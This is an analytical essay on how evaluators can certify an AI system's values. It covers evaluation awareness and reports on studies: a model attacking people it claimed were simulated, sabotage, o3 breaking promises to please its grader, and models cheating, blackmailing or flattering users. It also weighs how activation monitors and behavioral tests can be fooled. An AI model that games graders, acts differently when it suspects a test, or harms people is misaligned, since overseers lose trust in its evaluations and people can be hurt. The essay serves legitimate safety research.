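Suppose tests and real jobs are equally common, and one clue lets the system guess correctly which it is facing 60 percent of the time. I(Z; R) is then about 0.02, measured with natural logarithms, and V is at most 20 percentage points. If the clue is right 99 percent of the time, the limit on V is more than 100 points, so it rules nothing out. To keep V within 0.1 points, the same size as the sampling limit from 3,000 clean tests, the evaluator would have to ensure that the system guesses correctly no more than 50.05 percent of the time. That would be extremely hard, especially since Z includes the tasks themselves. An evaluator can at least measure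 how well a model tells tests from real jobs. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) set out to do this as part of their work in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*.

### A certificate from a few questions

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) reaches a much more hopeful conclusion. Its goal is something like a driver's test that a person could give to any robot, with as few questions as possible. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify a robot's values across infinitely many environments.

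The privacy example shows how a few questions can be enough. Suppose the company wants its assistant to mask a customer record whenever this takes less than 30 minutes, and masking always takes 5, 10, 20, 40 or 60 minutes. If the assistant gives a fixed weight to each record and each minute, and never makes a mistake, the evaluator only has to ask two questions: whether it masks at 20 minutes, and whether it declines at 40. An assistant that masks at 20 will also mask at 5 and 10, and one that declines at 40 will also decline at 60, so an assistant that does both will choose correctly however many jobs it does.

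Amin and Singh's gambles can extend this to more complicated rewards. Suppose a state should score 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. An agent with the right values should prefer a gamble with a 71 percent chance of the best state and a 29 percent chance of the worst, but refuse it if the chance of the best is only 69 percent. Finding an unknown reward takes a long search, but checking whether it is close to a known target takes only one question on each side of the target. The evaluator could put all the questions from one side in one environment and the rest in another.

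To get so much from so few questions, the evaluator has to assume a great deal:

- The agent maximizes a reward function and chooses optimally, both in the test and afterward.
- The reward function has a known form, such as a weighted sum of features that the evaluator can list.
- The evaluator knows which values are acceptable, precisely enough to work out the right answers.
- The agent uses the same reward function in the test as in later use.

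Brown and colleagues offer heuristic tests for cases where a tester can't inspect the robot's rewards and sees only its actions in an ordinary environment. These tests don't carry the same guarantee.

The two papers are compatible because they start from different assumptions. Santos-Grueiro assumes that some acceptable and unacceptable hypotheses predict the same behavior throughout the test, while Brown and colleagues assume enough about the agent to rule out such pairs. Brown and colleagues' assumptions may be reasonable for a simple robot whose designers wrote its planning software. They are much less plausible for language models, whose choices vary with wording and whose trade-offs can change when someone adds a probability to the prompt. For example, an assistant that masks at 20 minutes might not mask at 10 if the request is phrased differently.

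### When a model suspects a test

Current models often consider whether someone is testing them. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute published findings from tests of unreleased models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96 percent of runs of one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

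That figure doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in 96 percent of runs. It may have considered that it was being tested and dismissed the idea, or carried on as before. It is also unclear how often the same model suspects a test in real use. If it does so in 96 percent of real jobs too, the suspicion doesn't help it tell tests from real jobs.

Another measurement comes closer to showing how awareness of a test affects behavior. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses audits in which an investigator used tools for reading the model's internal states, and a judge model then scored each transcript. The judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic didn't estimate how much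 this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

Throwing out the transcripts in which awareness affected a choice would leave 1,710 of 3,000 clean tests and raise the upper limit only from 0.1 to 0.18 percent, but the remaining tests would no longer be a random sample. A model is probably more likely to suspect a test when the situation is unusual or the stakes are high, so this would discard many of the tests that matter most.

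Suspicion can cause violations as well as prevent them. A model may behave better than usual if it thinks it is being watched, which makes a clean record less reassuring, but it may behave worse if it thinks everyone in a scenario is imaginary. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the AI Security Institute's incident by running simulated versions of it. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so.

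Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This is evidence against the explanation that the model had acceptable values and a false belief that its victims were simulated. The researchers recommend treating such attacks as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that easily persuades itself that its victims are imaginary is dangerous however much it cares about real people.

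Evaluators have begun to qualify their claims. UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, but cautioned that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios and that evaluation awareness remained a problem.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can change what a model believes about a test instead of hiding the test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the study of OpenAI's o3 mentioned earlier. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader and another authority wanted opposite things. They trained another copy on a set with the preferences reversed. Both copies then did the same tasks, with no mention of those preferences in the prompt. Stating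 them there could have revealed the test. When the researchers tried this with GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote code in the style the user preferred.

An earlier version of the method, which described only one authority's preference, didn't work. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leaders, then taught it that a fictional European law required a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leaders must support the law, and adopted the style. Reversing two opposing preferences avoids this problem. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each copy had learned to please.

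The most striking results come from a task that o3 could finish only by breaking its promise to be honest. The table shows what different agents should do, and how often an early and a late version of o3 from the same training run broke the promise.

| What the documents taught | An agent that follows the grader | An agent that follows the leaders | Early version broke promise | Late version broke promise |
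|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Breaks it | Keeps it | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished | Keeps it | Breaks it | 24% | 9% |

An agent with a firm rule about promises would keep them regardless of what it thought the grader wanted. The late version's rate of keeping promises differed by 78 percentage points depending on that belief, compared with 16 for the early version. Someone who had tested the late version only with an honest grader would have seen it keep 91 percent of its promises, and might have concluded that it valued honesty. In 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, while preferences among the other authorities changed little.

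This is good evidence about what the model was responding to, but it doesn't show why the model cared about the grader. The model might want approval for its own sake, or it might want to avoid retraining so it can pursue some other goal later. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. If the grader lost all influence over the model, only a model that wanted approval for its own sake would still have reason to please it.

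The results also apply only to the tasks tested and to versions of o3 without safety training, so they don't settle whether the model OpenAI released seeks reward. A small gap would be harder to interpret than a large one. It could mean that the model doesn't care about the grader, or that it failed to recall the documents, which happened often in some of the test environments. The method is therefore better at detecting reward-seeking than at ruling it out.

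### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look for evidence in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Apollo Research (2026), itself an outside evaluator, argues that outside evaluators need access to activations because a model capable of deception could recognize a test and appear harmless without mentioning the test in its written reasoning.

Readings of a model's internals can also be wrong. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. A monitor with a 5 percent false alarm rate would produce the same figure even if the model never thought about graders. The evidence for Claude Fable 5 is stronger because researchers suppressed the model's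 internal representation of a grader and found that its behavior changed and its training reward fell.

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, discusses four standards for internal readings, which the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed for measuring beliefs in language models. An evaluator who claimed to have found a model's regard for privacy could adapt them as follows:

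- The reading should be accurate in cases where the evaluator already knows the answer.
- It should be coherent, so that it stays the same when someone rephrases the situation.
- It should be uniform, so that the same method works for medical records and for salaries.
- The model should use what the reading detects, so that changing it changes how the model treats private records.

Meeting one of these standards isn't enough. A detector trained only for accuracy may pick up something that merely accompanied privacy in the training examples, such as the word "confidential". The standard about use has the best support so far. Zare cites research on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which changing internal representations of emotions altered how often the model cheated on tasks, attempted blackmail or flattered users. This shows that the representations affect behavior, but not that the model has stable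 values.

Even a good detector has limited power to certify a model's values. Suppose 100 of 10,000 models have a hidden aim, and a detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden aim | 90 | 10 |
| No hidden aim | 495 | 9,405 |

A clean reading lowers the chance of a hidden aim from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. But only 15 percent of flagged models have one, so a developer who rejected every flagged model would mostly reject harmless ones. The detector's error rates are also uncertain, because researchers usually have to estimate them on models they gave a hidden aim. A detector might miss more of the aims that arise by accident.

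A model's written reasoning is easier to read than its activations, but evaluators can't count on it staying informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behavior are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

### Evidence from training

Training records could show where a tendency came from. Comparing early and late versions of o3 suggests that something in training made the model more responsive to graders, which nobody could have learned from the late version alone. Records can also show a motive from a stage when the model still states it openly. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated in their written reasoning about what a grader would check. But a list of what training rewarded isn't enough to identify a model's motives, because very different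 motives can earn the same reward, as the behavioral selection model implies.

Outside evaluators often see little of this evidence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model can't catch incidents that happen during development, and asks for the same access as employees. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what was published, although it made no redactions.

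In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues separately that known misalignment is likely to do little harm and that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is "very unlikely". For the second claim, it relies on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behavior, an examination of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of the models themselves. Each of these supports only a weaker conclusion, such as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

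Combining pieces of evidence is reasonable if their errors are mostly independent. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, then finds four pieces of evidence that are each three times as likely if the model isn't misaligned. If the four are independent, together they lower the probability of misalignment to about 1.2 percent. But if all four rely on tests that the model recognized, they may amount to little more than one piece of evidence, which would lower the probability only to 25 percent. One limitation Anthropic lists for its argument is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

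### Whether behavior is all that matters

One reply to these difficulties is that the customer doesn't need to know the assistant's values. Stealing computing power does the same damage whatever the motive, and an assistant that behaves well in every job harms nobody, even if it wants something strange. On this view, internal evidence matters only if it helps predict what the assistant will do.

The reply is largely right, but behavioral tests still aren't sufficient. The customer cares about how the assistant will behave in future jobs, which the evaluator hasn't seen. Claims about values are useful because they help predict that behavior from past jobs. If the late version of o3 keeps promises because it values honesty, it should keep them even when the grader rewards something else. If it keeps them to please the grader, it probably won't. An evaluator who treated this difference as irrelevant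 would have no way to predict the 87 percent.

The reply does suggest a more modest kind of certificate. The company could restrict the assistant to the kinds of jobs it has tested and keep checking its work. If the company picks the jobs to check at random after they are finished, the assistant can't behave differently on the jobs that will be checked. Suppose the company fully checks 3 million jobs out of a billion and finds no violation. The upper limit on the violation rate is then about one in a million, or 1,000 violations among the billion jobs. Unlike the limit from 3,000 laboratory tests, this one holds even if the assistant can tell tests from real use, because every job in the sample was real.

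Such checks find violations only after they have happened, and they don't show how the assistant will behave on next year's jobs if those are different. They work best when each violation is minor and the company can repair the damage. For an assistant with access to a power grid, a single violation could be a disaster, so a limit of 1,000 in a billion would not be enough. The company would need a reason to expect good behavior in a situation that had never come up, and no count of past jobs can provide one.
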